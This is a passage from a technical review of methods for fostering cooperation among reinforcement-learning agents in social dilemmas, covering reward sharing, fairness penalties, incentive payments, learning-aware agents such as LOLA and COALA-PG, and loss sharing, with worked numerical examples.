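| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In every environment, agents had to share some of their reward to get good results. A sharing ratio of 0.25 was enough in Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away, and the open version of Harvest both needed a common reward.

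In Clean Up, agents with a common reward earned 45% less than agents with a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the weaker link between an agent's actions and its reward. Under a common reward, an agent gets the same amount whether it or another agent picks an apple, so it has difficulty learning which of its actions helped.

The self-interest study also found a ratio of 0.5 for Clean Up, with agents giving their own reward twice the weight of each other agent's. The two studies' results differ for the other games. In Commons Harvest, a ratio of 0.4 was enough in the self-interest study, while Guo and colleagues' agents kept improving up to a ratio of 1. Sharing also raised returns in SocialJax's Mushrooms by nearly 80%, although the self-interest study concluded that its mushroom game was not a social dilemma. The studies used different versions of the games and trained agents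 differently. If the selfish agents in SocialJax also failed to learn the long-term value of some mushrooms, sharing could have helped them even if the game was not a social dilemma. A measured self-interest level therefore depends on both the game and how the agents are trained.

### Penalising inequality

Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents lose reward when they earn less than others and, usually to a smaller extent, when they earn more. Demir and colleagues write the rule as

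r̂_i = r_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where the sums run over all the other agents, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. Suppose two agents have running totals of 10 and 4, α is 5 and β is 0.05. The poorer agent loses 5 × 6 = 30 points at that step, and the richer one loses 0.3. Nobody receives these points, so the method isn't budget-balanced. The penalty is also zero when everyone has nothing.

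In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested inequity aversion with these values of α and β and found little cooperation. The rewards in their prisoner's dilemma explain part of the result. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a player that exploits a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The inequity penalties lower the exploiter's reward to −0.15, which is still better than −1, and the exploited cooperator's reward to −18. β would have to be above one third to remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Even then, mutual defection would remain an equilibrium, because no value of α makes being exploited better than mutual defection.

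Social value orientation sets a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues introduced it to this field in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using an idea from social psychology. The current division is an angle:

θ_i = arctan(average reward of the others / agent i's reward)

The agent trains on r_i − w|θ_target − θ_i|, where r_i is its own reward, w sets the strength of the penalty, and θ_i is the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. If an agent has 3 points and the others average 4, θ_i is about 53°. With a target of 45°, the penalty is zero when the agent's reward equals the others' average, and with a target of 90°, it is zero when all the reward goes to the others.

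Guo and colleagues compared five targets in SocialJax. The table shows three of the games.

| Environment | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |

Aiming for equality almost solved Coins but did not help in Harvest, where agents that strip the map bare can all be equally poor. The 0° agents, which Guo and colleagues call individualistic, did worse than ordinary selfish agents in several games, scoring 12 instead of 39 in Coins and 6 instead of 232 in Mushrooms. This is probably because a 0° target penalises an agent whenever the others earn anything, which gives it a reason to harm them.

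### When agents have unequal opportunities

Inequality can also arise when everyone cooperates. Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest gave agents unequal rewards per apple. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

Demir and colleagues make three changes to inequity aversion and social value orientation. First, they score each agent within its own range of outcomes, as in their example of the prisoner with an earlier conviction. Second, they multiply each agent's penalty by a weight specific to that agent, φ_i, which should be higher for agents whose actions affect the environment more. Third, they let agents rely on local information. Each agent sees how well the agents within its view are doing, and those agents pass on their most recent information about everyone else.

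In Coins with unequal rewards, agents with the revised inequity aversion learned to collect only their own coins. With the original version, agents cooperated only partially, especially the one with the higher reward. In Harvest, the revised methods increased returns and removed most of the difference in how often the two types of agent were out of the game. Demir and colleagues ran ten trials per method. They tested the three changes only in combination, so the contribution of each is unknown.

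They also chose the weights by hand. With inequity aversion in Coins, φ was 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward agent, which fits the principle. In another version, when one particular agent took the other's coin, only coins of the taker's colour appeared for the next 25 steps. That agent had a φ of 8, while the ordinary agent had 13.5. It isn't obvious that the ordinary agent had more influence, although it earned more when both were selfish. Someone has to decide which agent is privileged before the method can be used to hold that agent to a higher standard.

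The range of outcomes can also be misleading, because it comes from what an agent has experienced so far. Suppose agent A's running total has varied between 0 and 10 and is now 5. A has kept agent B away from the apples, so B's total is only 1, the highest it has ever been. A's score is 0.5 and B's is 1, so the method would treat B as better off.

### Combining altruism with fairness

An agent that cares only about equality may accept equal poverty, and one that cares only about others may let them take everything. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two concerns in one formula. For two agents it is

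u = (αR_self^ρ + (1 − α)R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is an agent's return from the current step onwards, so the agent considers future rewards instead of comparing past ones. The weight α sets how selfish the agent is. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary mixture, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. The table shows how an agent with α = 0.3 would value three ways to divide 10 points.

| Own return | Other's return | Value with ρ = 1 | Value with ρ = 0.2 |
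|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.68 |

The agent would prefer to give everything away under the ordinary mixture, but it prefers an equal split when ρ is 0.2. The second setting isn't budget-balanced, because the two agents' values add up to only about 1.7 when one agent has all 10 points.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Pairs with the combined preferences (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.2) earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs trained on their average reward, 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish pairs. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs with the combined preferences, whereas in all ten runs with the average reward, one agent cleaned while the other ate.

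The agents trained on the average reward were already trying to maximise the total, so their lower score was another failure of learning. A preference for fairness may have helped by making the arrangement with a single cleaner unattractive. In larger groups, a strong preference for equal rewards could be a disadvantage because it would discourage fixed roles like the cleaners and eaters in Gemp and colleagues' groups.

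In two-player Harvest, the combined preferences yielded 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the average reward. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the difference could be luck. Fairness seemed to contribute little in Harvest. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference in groups of five, while lowering α prevented the collapse in returns in two-player groups.

### Letting agents pay each other

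In the methods above, the designer decides how rewards change. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) instead gives agents an extra action that rewards another agent. The agents have to learn when to use it, so in a long game they must learn a policy for gifts as well as one for play. Gifting is budget-balanced only if the giver loses what the receiver gains. In Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), agents evaluate one another, and these peer evaluations change the rewards they learn from.

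In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues have each agent learn a function that gives the others extra reward based on their actions. The agent adjusts this function by working out how the extra reward will change what the others learn, and how that will affect its own reward. To do this, it has to see their actions and have access to their policies. The agent learns which actions to reward, so nobody has to label actions as cooperative. The method isn't budget-balanced, because the giver's reward doesn't fall by the amount the receiver gains.

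Altmann and colleagues point out that incentives that suit one scale of rewards can be too small for another. In MATE, an earlier method, agents acknowledge each other with tokens of a fixed value. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, a token must be worth at least 1 for cooperation to be worthwhile. If every reward becomes five times larger, the token must be worth at least 5, although the dilemma is the same. D3C has a similar weakness, because a value of ε that suits one scale of rewards may be too high or too low for another.

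Their own method, DRIVE, calculates payments from differences between agents' rewards:

1. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current training epoch minus the reported reward.
3. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own reward.

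Suppose a defector gets 0 by exploiting a cooperator whose average reward is −3. The cooperator responds with a transfer of −3 − 0 = −3, which takes 3 from the defector's reward and adds it to the cooperator's. The defector now has −3 and the cooperator has 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. This remains true if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount, because the transfer is calculated from the rewards.

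The swap is exact only if the cooperator's average has already fallen to −3. After a long period of mutual cooperation, its average would be close to −1, so it would reply to a first defection with about −1. The defector would then end up with about −1, so it would neither gain nor lose much by defecting instead of cooperating.

DRIVE is budget-balanced with two agents but generally not with more. If a defector exploits two cooperators that each average −3, the defector loses 3 points and each cooperator gains 3, so the group's training rewards rise by 3. The method can also penalise harmless behaviour. Suppose an agent in Harvest picks an apple worth 1 next to a neighbour that averages 0.1 per step and sends no report. The agent is left with 0.1 and the neighbour gains 0.9. This may encourage restraint, but the agent loses the same amount whether or not the apple was safe to take.

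Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. When rewards stayed the same, agents trained with DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in Coins and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training. In one test the scale rose steadily to five times its original value, and in another it shrank to about 2%. In two further tests it changed in sudden steps and in a fading oscillation.

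DRIVE's results hardly changed, apart from brief drops when the oscillation brought all rewards close to zero. MATE's results stayed stable only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and it sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. Learning to Incentivize Others remained stable in four-player Coins but got worse elsewhere.

In these tests, the scale changed equally for every agent. DRIVE compares raw rewards, which Demir and colleagues object to. If one agent earned 1.5 per apple and another earned 0.5, DRIVE would tend to move reward from the first to the second even if both were harvesting responsibly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes similar agents.

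None of these methods requires labels for cooperative and defecting actions, but they need different information and have different effects on the total reward.

| Method | What agents need to know | What the designer sets | Is it budget-balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exchange | Everyone's rewards | The share each agent keeps | Yes |
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's recent rewards | α, β and how quickly old rewards fade | No |
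| Social value orientation | Everyone's rewards | Target angle and penalty weight | No |
| Demir and colleagues' versions | Recent results of visible agents, and reports about the rest | The same settings, plus a weight for each agent | No |
| Altruism with fairness | Everyone's returns | α and ρ | With two agents, only if ρ = 1 or returns are equal |
| Gifting | When a gift will pay off | Size and source of gifts | Only if givers pay the full amount |
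| Learning to Incentivize Others | Others' actions and policies | Largest payment and the cost of paying | No |
| DRIVE | Neighbours' reports and replies | Who counts as a neighbour | With two agents |

### Learning a reward from ranked outcomes

A designer may find it easier to judge how well a group did than to write a formula for each agent's reward. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranks recordings of play and learns a reward from the ranking. The goal is resilient groups, which can withstand a disruption, such as a sudden shortage, and recover from it. The main test is a small version of Harvest, where two agents on an eight-by-eight grid share a tree with 16 apples.

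They score each recording on how much each agent has eaten, how many apples remain, how unequal consumption is and how long agents go without food. For each measure, they compare a disrupted game with an undisrupted one, both while conditions worsen and during the recovery. They then combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which weights the lowest score most heavily. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57, so a group can't make up for severe hunger by doing well on everything else.

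The next step is to find a reward function, R, that gives a higher total to the more resilient of two recordings. One version treats the ranking as a matter of probability:

P(recording 1 ranks above recording 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards for the two recordings. If they are 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed rankings as likely as possible. The function can be a weighted sum of features the designer chose, a weighted sum of the raw game state, or a neural network.

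Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then trained new agents on their individual rewards, on the learned reward, or on a combination of the two. The combination sustained cooperation, reduced the number of games in which the apples ran out, and maintained performance under disruption. This is consistent with the Clean Up results in SocialJax, where agents also did better when they kept some individual incentive. The learned reward depends on the state of the whole game, so an agent trained on it alone may learn little about which of its own actions helped.

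The method doesn't label any action or policy, and the learned reward isn't meant to preserve the original total. Instead, the designer exercises judgement by choosing the measures. If the designer had omitted hunger, for example, a group that left one agent without food for long periods could have ranked higher, and the next agents would have learned from a reward that favoured such groups.

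## Agents that take their partners' learning into account

Changing rewards works only for agents whose owners agree to it. The third approach uses learning-aware agents, which keep their own rewards but take into account how their behaviour affects what their partners learn. Researchers also call this approach opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential partner.

The case for leaving rewards unchanged is strong, because nobody has to label actions or decide how much one agent should care about another. If an agent cooperates because cooperating increases its own reward, its owner has no reason to retrain it to be more selfish. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) also argue that methods like Lerer and Peysakhovich's are less general because they write reciprocity directly into the algorithm. They wanted agents to discover reciprocity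 for themselves.

### How one agent can shape another

In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff in that round by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. Agent 1 cooperates with probability s after its partner has cooperated and with probability t after its partner has defected. Over a long game, their average rewards per round are

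agent 1: 2q − t − (s − t)q
agent 2: 2t + (2(s − t) − 1)q

If agent 2 follows its own reward, it learns to cooperate more when s − t is above one half and less when it is below. Agent 1's policy therefore determines what agent 2 learns.

| Agent 1's policy | s | t | What agent 2 learns | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | To defect | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | To defect | −1 | 2 |
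| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | To cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Extortion | 0.6 | 0 | To cooperate | 1.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row, agent 1 cooperates just enough to make cooperating better for agent 2 than defecting, and keeps most of the benefit for itself. Game theorists call such strategies extortion, and William Press and Freeman Dyson described them in 2012.

An independent learner in agent 1's position would not discover tit-for-tat or extortion. If it treats q as fixed, each extra act of cooperation reduces its payoff by 1, so it lowers both s and t until it always defects.

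### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, adds the missing effect. Instead of maximising its reward against its partner's current policy, a LOLA agent maximises the reward it expects after its partner has taken one more learning step. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of their policies, and δ and η are step sizes, agent 1 changes its parameters by

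δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The symbol ∇₁ means the slope with respect to agent 1's parameters, and ∇₂ the slope with respect to agent 2's. An independent learner uses only the first term. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In the example, let s and t both be 0.5, q be 0.2 and η be 0.1. The ordinary slope for s is −0.2, so an independent learner would lower s. The extra term is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, because agent 1 gains 2 for each unit of q, and each unit of s raises agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 2. The total is +0.2, so a LOLA agent raises s. For t, both terms are negative, so the agent lowers it. The agent therefore becomes more willing to reward cooperation and less willing to reward defection, although it is only trying to increase its own reward.

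Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Independent learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned something close to tit-for-tat. An agent earned more by switching from independent learning to LOLA, but gained nothing further from a more elaborate version that anticipated LOLA's own updates. LOLA had the highest average return in a tournament against other learning algorithms. Pairs of LOLA agents also cooperated in a grid game that required recurrent neural networks.

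An agent using LOLA needs to know its partner's policy parameters and reward function to calculate the second term. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates the parameters from the partner's behaviour, but the formula still contains the partner's return, which a real partner may keep private.

The method also assumes that the partner is an independent learner taking a step of known size. When two LOLA agents are paired, this assumption is false for both, and for several years it was unclear why they cooperated anyway.

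### Learning from a whole sequence of games

An agent doesn't need a formula for its partner's learning if it can watch the partner learn. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, train agents on long sequences of games. They call the method COALA-PG, and it works as follows:

1. The learning-aware agent plays a batch of B games in parallel with an independent learner.
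2. The independent learner updates its policy using the whole batch, and then the two play another batch.
3. This repeats for M rounds of games. The learning-aware agent keeps its parameters fixed but remembers every earlier game in its own sequence, so it can change its behaviour as its partner changes.
4. At the end, the learning-aware agent updates its parameters to increase its total reward over the whole sequence.

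For the learning-aware agent, the partner's learning is now part of the environment, so the agent can discover by ordinary trial and error that a sacrifice in an early game leads to higher rewards in later ones. It needs neither its partner's parameters nor the second-order slopes in LOLA's formula, which take a lot of computation and are noisy to estimate.

The difficult part is giving each action the right amount of credit. An action affects the rest of its own game directly. It also has a small effect on the partner's next update, and through that update on every parallel game in later rounds. COALA-PG credits an action with

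(1/B) × (later reward in the same game) + (1/B) × (reward in all B parallel games of later rounds)

Suppose B is 100, and cooperating once loses an agent 1 point now but makes its partner slightly more cooperative, which gains the agent 0.02 points in each of the 100 later games. The later gains add up to 2 points, which outweighs the loss, and COALA-PG gives the act a credit of −0.01 + 0.02 = +0.01. M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, doesn't divide the immediate loss by B, so it gives the same act a credit of −1 + 0.02 = −0.98 and discourages it. The larger the batch, the more M-FOS overweights the immediate loss relative to the later benefit.

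Meulemans and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, using recurrent networks that could remember the whole sequence. Against independent learners, COALA-PG agents rarely defected at first, while their partners were learning to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less. When the researchers trained groups containing both kinds of learner, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, but M-FOS agents did not. The agents weren't told whom they were playing and had to infer this from their partner's behaviour. Each result comes from five training runs.

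The second test, CleanUp-lite, has no action called "cooperate". It has the same name and grid size as the two-player game that Morri and colleagues used, and its agents can also zap each other. At each step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35. An apple appears at every step if the river is clean, with probability two thirds if one cell is dirty, with probability one third if two are, and never if three or more are. The game starts with three dirty cells, and agents clean a cell by walking over it.

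COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the earlier rules. Independent learners paired with COALA-PG agents zapped less and did more of the cleaning. The COALA-PG agents exploited these learners, but the learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods. When COALA-PG agents played one another, they zapped less and divided the cleaning more evenly.

These results are better evidence than those from the prisoner's dilemma that shaping works without labelled actions, but the game is still small, and both agents see all of it. Independent learners learn it so slowly that Meulemans and colleagues did not train them from scratch. An agent can learn to shape its partner only if the partner changes noticeably within the sequence of games, which would be harder to arrange in a game that takes millions of episodes to learn.

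### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain why agents trained to exploit others end up cooperating. They use a version of the prisoner's dilemma simple enough to calculate exactly. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

Learning-aware agents first learned to extort independent learners, even when they started by always defecting. When two such agents then trained against each other, their policies became cooperative. The two-number policies above show why. Suppose both agents use the extortion policy, with s = 0.6 and t = 0. Each returns only 60% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both get 0. If agent 1 now cooperates after a tenth of its partner's defections, it cooperates in about 14% of rounds and its partner in about 9%.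 Agent 1's average reward rises from 0 to about 0.03, because each act of cooperation lowers its reward by 1 and brings back 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Agent 2 has the same incentive, so each agent's attempt at extortion makes it profitable for the other to cooperate.

Learning-aware agents have to learn extortion before they learn to cooperate, and for that they need partners they can extort. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups made up only of learning-aware agents couldn't escape mutual defection. No agent changed its policy during a sequence of games, so none could observe that its behaviour affected what others learned. In mixed groups, always defecting was no longer an equilibrium. The learning-aware agents moved away from defection by exploiting the independent learners, and then moved from extortion towards cooperation because they also played one another.

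The same account explains LOLA. A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner, which gives it an incentive to extort. But the simulated learner starts from the real partner's current policy and takes only a step or so, so it still behaves much like another LOLA agent. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of simulated steps, and the agents' rewards fell. Agents trained with 20 steps could still push a new independent learner into unfair cooperation, so they had become extorters rather than unconditional defectors. Adding back some of the incentive to respond to the partner's current policy improved their results.

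### Adapting within a single game

COALA-PG still needs two kinds of agent, one that learns quickly and one that observes that learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that the same agent can do both. A neural network with a memory can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. This adaptation can replace the independent learner's parameter updates.

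The experiments used the same prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per game. Agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed partner whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. They were not told which kind of partner they had.

The researchers compared A2C, a standard algorithm for independent learners, with Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before acting, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then makes the actions that led to higher rewards slightly more likely. If one action looks 10 points better than the other, its odds rise by about 10%. The agent plays 20,000 games this way, retrains the network on all its games so far, and repeats the process 30 times.

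With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another in all the main experiments, which Weis and colleagues ran with ten random seeds. To find out why, they separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed partners. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to whatever pays can be led into unfair cooperation.
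3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and training then reinforced the cooperative behaviour.
4. In the mixed group, these pressures act together. The fixed partners make it worthwhile to keep adapting, which leaves the agents open to extortion by one another.

The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. In the second stage, the new A2C agent averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point available from mutual cooperation, so it was clearly exploiting its partner. But its irregular behaviour suggested it had found a complicated weakness in its partner rather than a simple way to extort it. The PPI agent averaged about 0.9, and the evidence that it extorted its partner is that it scored higher than its partner did. In the third stage, PPI agents settled into cooperation. A2C agents moved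 towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of a game whether its partner was fixed or learning, and gave it the fixed partners' probabilities. In the second, they removed the fixed partners. The agents ended in mutual defection both times. The first result is more informative because the only change was that agents no longer had to identify their partners, and they still met just as many kinds. In the second experiment, the researchers also replaced the PPI agents' initial training data with random play, so they changed two things at once.

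The fixed partners probably didn't teach cooperation directly. In the simplified game above, where a partner responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating is the better choice only if s − t is above one half. If s and t are drawn at random between 0 and 1, this happens one time in eight. An agent trained on such partners would mostly learn to defect. Weis and colleagues observed high rates of defection against fixed partners that didn't play something like tit-for-tat.

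This method needs no information about the partner's rewards, parameters or learning rule. Weis and colleagues suggest that it could suit large language models, which already train on varied material and adapt to what they read. But the researchers tested it only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they could create varied partners by drawing five numbers for each. In Harvest, a partner whose network had random parameters would mostly wander around the map. To get partners that cooperate to different degrees and under different conditions, the designer might have to specify or train those behaviours, and so might need labels even though the agents would not.

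### A game in which shaping has no effect

Gemp and colleagues argue that some games can't be fixed by changing how agents learn. In their example, agent 1 chooses a number x₁ between 0 and 1, agent 2 chooses x₂, and their losses are

f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ)
f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. A higher number costs the agent that chooses it and helps its partner. The table shows the losses when κ is 0.25.

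| x₁ | x₂ | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 1 | 4.75 |

Each agent does best by choosing 0 whatever its partner does, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0), which also has the highest total loss of any pair of choices. The total loss is 8 at the equilibrium and 3.5 for the best pair, so the price of anarchy is about 2.29. Gemp and colleagues give it as 1/κ, which would be 4, but that is each agent's loss at the equilibrium. Dividing that by the lowest possible average loss per agent, 2 − κ, gives the correct value, 1/(κ(2 − κ)). The correction doesn't affect their argument, since both expressions grow without limit as κ approaches 0.

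LOLA doesn't help in this game. Agent 2 follows the slope 2x₂, which doesn't contain x₁, so agent 1 can't change the direction in which agent 2 learns. The extra term in LOLA's update is therefore zero, and two LOLA agents reach (0, 0) just as independent learners do. Gemp and colleagues add that more foresight wouldn't help, because an agent that knows its partner will end at 0 still does best by choosing 0. They conclude that "the fault lies in the game, not the learning". D3C changes the game instead. If each agent gave a tenth of its loss to its partner, the loss at equilibrium would fall from 4 to about 3.1.

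This objection is fair and applies to more than one unusual game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0, an agent that cooperates with probability p gets 2q − p from a partner that cooperates with probability q. The slope of the partner's own payoff with respect to q is −1 whatever p is, so LOLA's extra term is again zero. The same is true with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1.

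But the agents in these examples choose once, without seeing each other's choice. LOLA and its successors were designed for agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds. Suppose the agents in Gemp and colleagues' game play repeatedly, and each chooses 0.87 until the other chooses less, then chooses 0 forever. An agent that drops to 0 saves 0.75 in that round and loses 2.25 in every later one. Keeping to 0.87 is therefore an equilibrium if the agents value the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. In this repeated game, agent 1's policy affects what agent 2 gains by cooperating, so shaping can work.

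Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that agents learn it. Meulemans and colleagues point to the folk theorems, which show that most games of this kind have infinitely many equilibria. Always choosing 0 remains one of them. Cooperation also requires that the agents not know exactly when the game will end. In a game with a known last round, a perfect reasoner defects in that round because no punishment can follow, and the same logic then applies to each earlier round in turn. Weis and colleagues use a fixed length of 100 rounds but consider this long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

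The objection therefore describes a limit of the approach. If agents meet only once, or can't see what their partners did, they can't make their cooperation depend on their partners' actions, and changing their rewards may be the only option.

### When nobody sees the helpful act

Some helpful acts leave no visible trace. In Harvest, an agent with no others nearby may leave an apple unpicked to help the patch regrow. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards call such acts hidden gifts and study them in a small game they built.

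Two agents move around a four-by-four grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 when both doors are open, so the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it. An episode lasts at most 150 steps.

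The agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so the game isn't a social dilemma. It tests whether agents can learn that a helpful act led to a later reward, without also giving them a reason to be selfish.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms, several of them designed for teams. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than random agents. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When the researchers also told them their own last action, agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method succeeded much more often than random agents, though results varied widely between runs. The team algorithms tested this way still failed. Apparently, an agent has to remember its own gift to connect it with the reward that follows.

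Malenfant and Richards then added two versions of LOLA to the plain method. Given enough training, both solved the task about as often as the researchers' own method, self-correction, but they learned less steadily. On an overall measure of success, the typical LOLA agent did slightly worse than an agent without LOLA. Modelling the partner's learning therefore helped little here, even though LOLA had access to the partner's policy.

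Self-correction changes an agent's update to account for how the shared reward depends on policies that are still changing. It uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both. The correction made learning more reliable without access to the partner, but the agent has to know which part of its reward is shared. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the correction, agents competed for the key and stopped dropping it.

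The task barely tests the extortion route, because an agent can extort its partner only if it has something to gain by withholding help. The route also requires an agent to detect and respond to its partner's behaviour, but here a partner can't see whether the agent has dropped the key. In all the successful tests of COALA-PG and in-context adaptation, agents could see the whole game or both players' moves.

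Malenfant and Richards also tried rewarding the helpful act itself, by giving an agent 1 point the first time it dropped the key after opening its door. Agents learned to open both doors sooner than with the original rewards, though they still had difficulty. When the researchers instead penalised agents for holding on to the key after using it, the agents avoided picking it up.

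## Whether agents can safely share losses, and whether total loss is the right goal

An agent that trains on other agents' losses partly serves their goals, so its results depend on what they send it and whether they are honest. A reciprocating agent can stop cooperating with a partner that exploits it, but a D3C agent can only change how it divides its own loss and has to train on whatever share of a loss another agent passes to it. Even if all the agents are honest, minimizing their total loss may harm one of them or people outside the group.

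### When only one agent shares

The two agents in the earlier example have losses x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² and x₂² + (x₁ − 1)². Each ends up with a loss of 1 if neither shares, and 0.5 if each passes half of its loss to the other. The table adds three cases in which the agents behave differently from each other.

| Arrangement | x₁ | x₂ | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent shares | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
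| Both pass on half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only agent 1 passes on half | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| Both pass on half, but agent 2 ignores what it receives | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Both pass on half, but agent 2 reports ten times its loss | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.65 | 0.017 |

When only agent 1 passes on half of its loss, agent 2 trains on its own loss plus half of agent 1's, so it raises its number to help agent 1. Agent 1 trains on half of its own loss. Halving a loss doesn't change where it is lowest, so agent 1 still chooses 0, and the agent that shares is the one that gains. Gemp and colleagues describe passing on a loss as stealing. In D3C as it stands, the agent that steals is "always able to force a transaction", and Gemp and colleagues say that a market of agents would also need a negotiation phase in which agents could refuse.

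Agent 2 can respond by passing on some of its own loss. If it can choose only its weights, its best response is to pass on half, which brings both losses to 0.5. Equal sharing is then stable, because neither agent gains by changing its weights alone. This no longer holds if an agent can ignore the losses it receives, as in the fourth row. By ignoring them, agent 2 halves its own loss and leaves agent 1 worse off than if neither had shared.

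These examples use a shared loss as a training signal and judge each agent by its original loss. Real payments can change which agent ends up worse off. Suppose each agent earns 5 minus its loss, and agent 1 hands over half of its earnings. Both agents choose the same numbers as in the third row, so agent 1 earns 4.56 and keeps 2.28, while agent 2 earns 3.89 and ends up with 6.17. Without sharing, each would have earned 4. Agent 1 is now worse off instead of agent 2, so agents that exchange real money have to agree on a price as well as a share.

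### Exaggerated and mismatched losses

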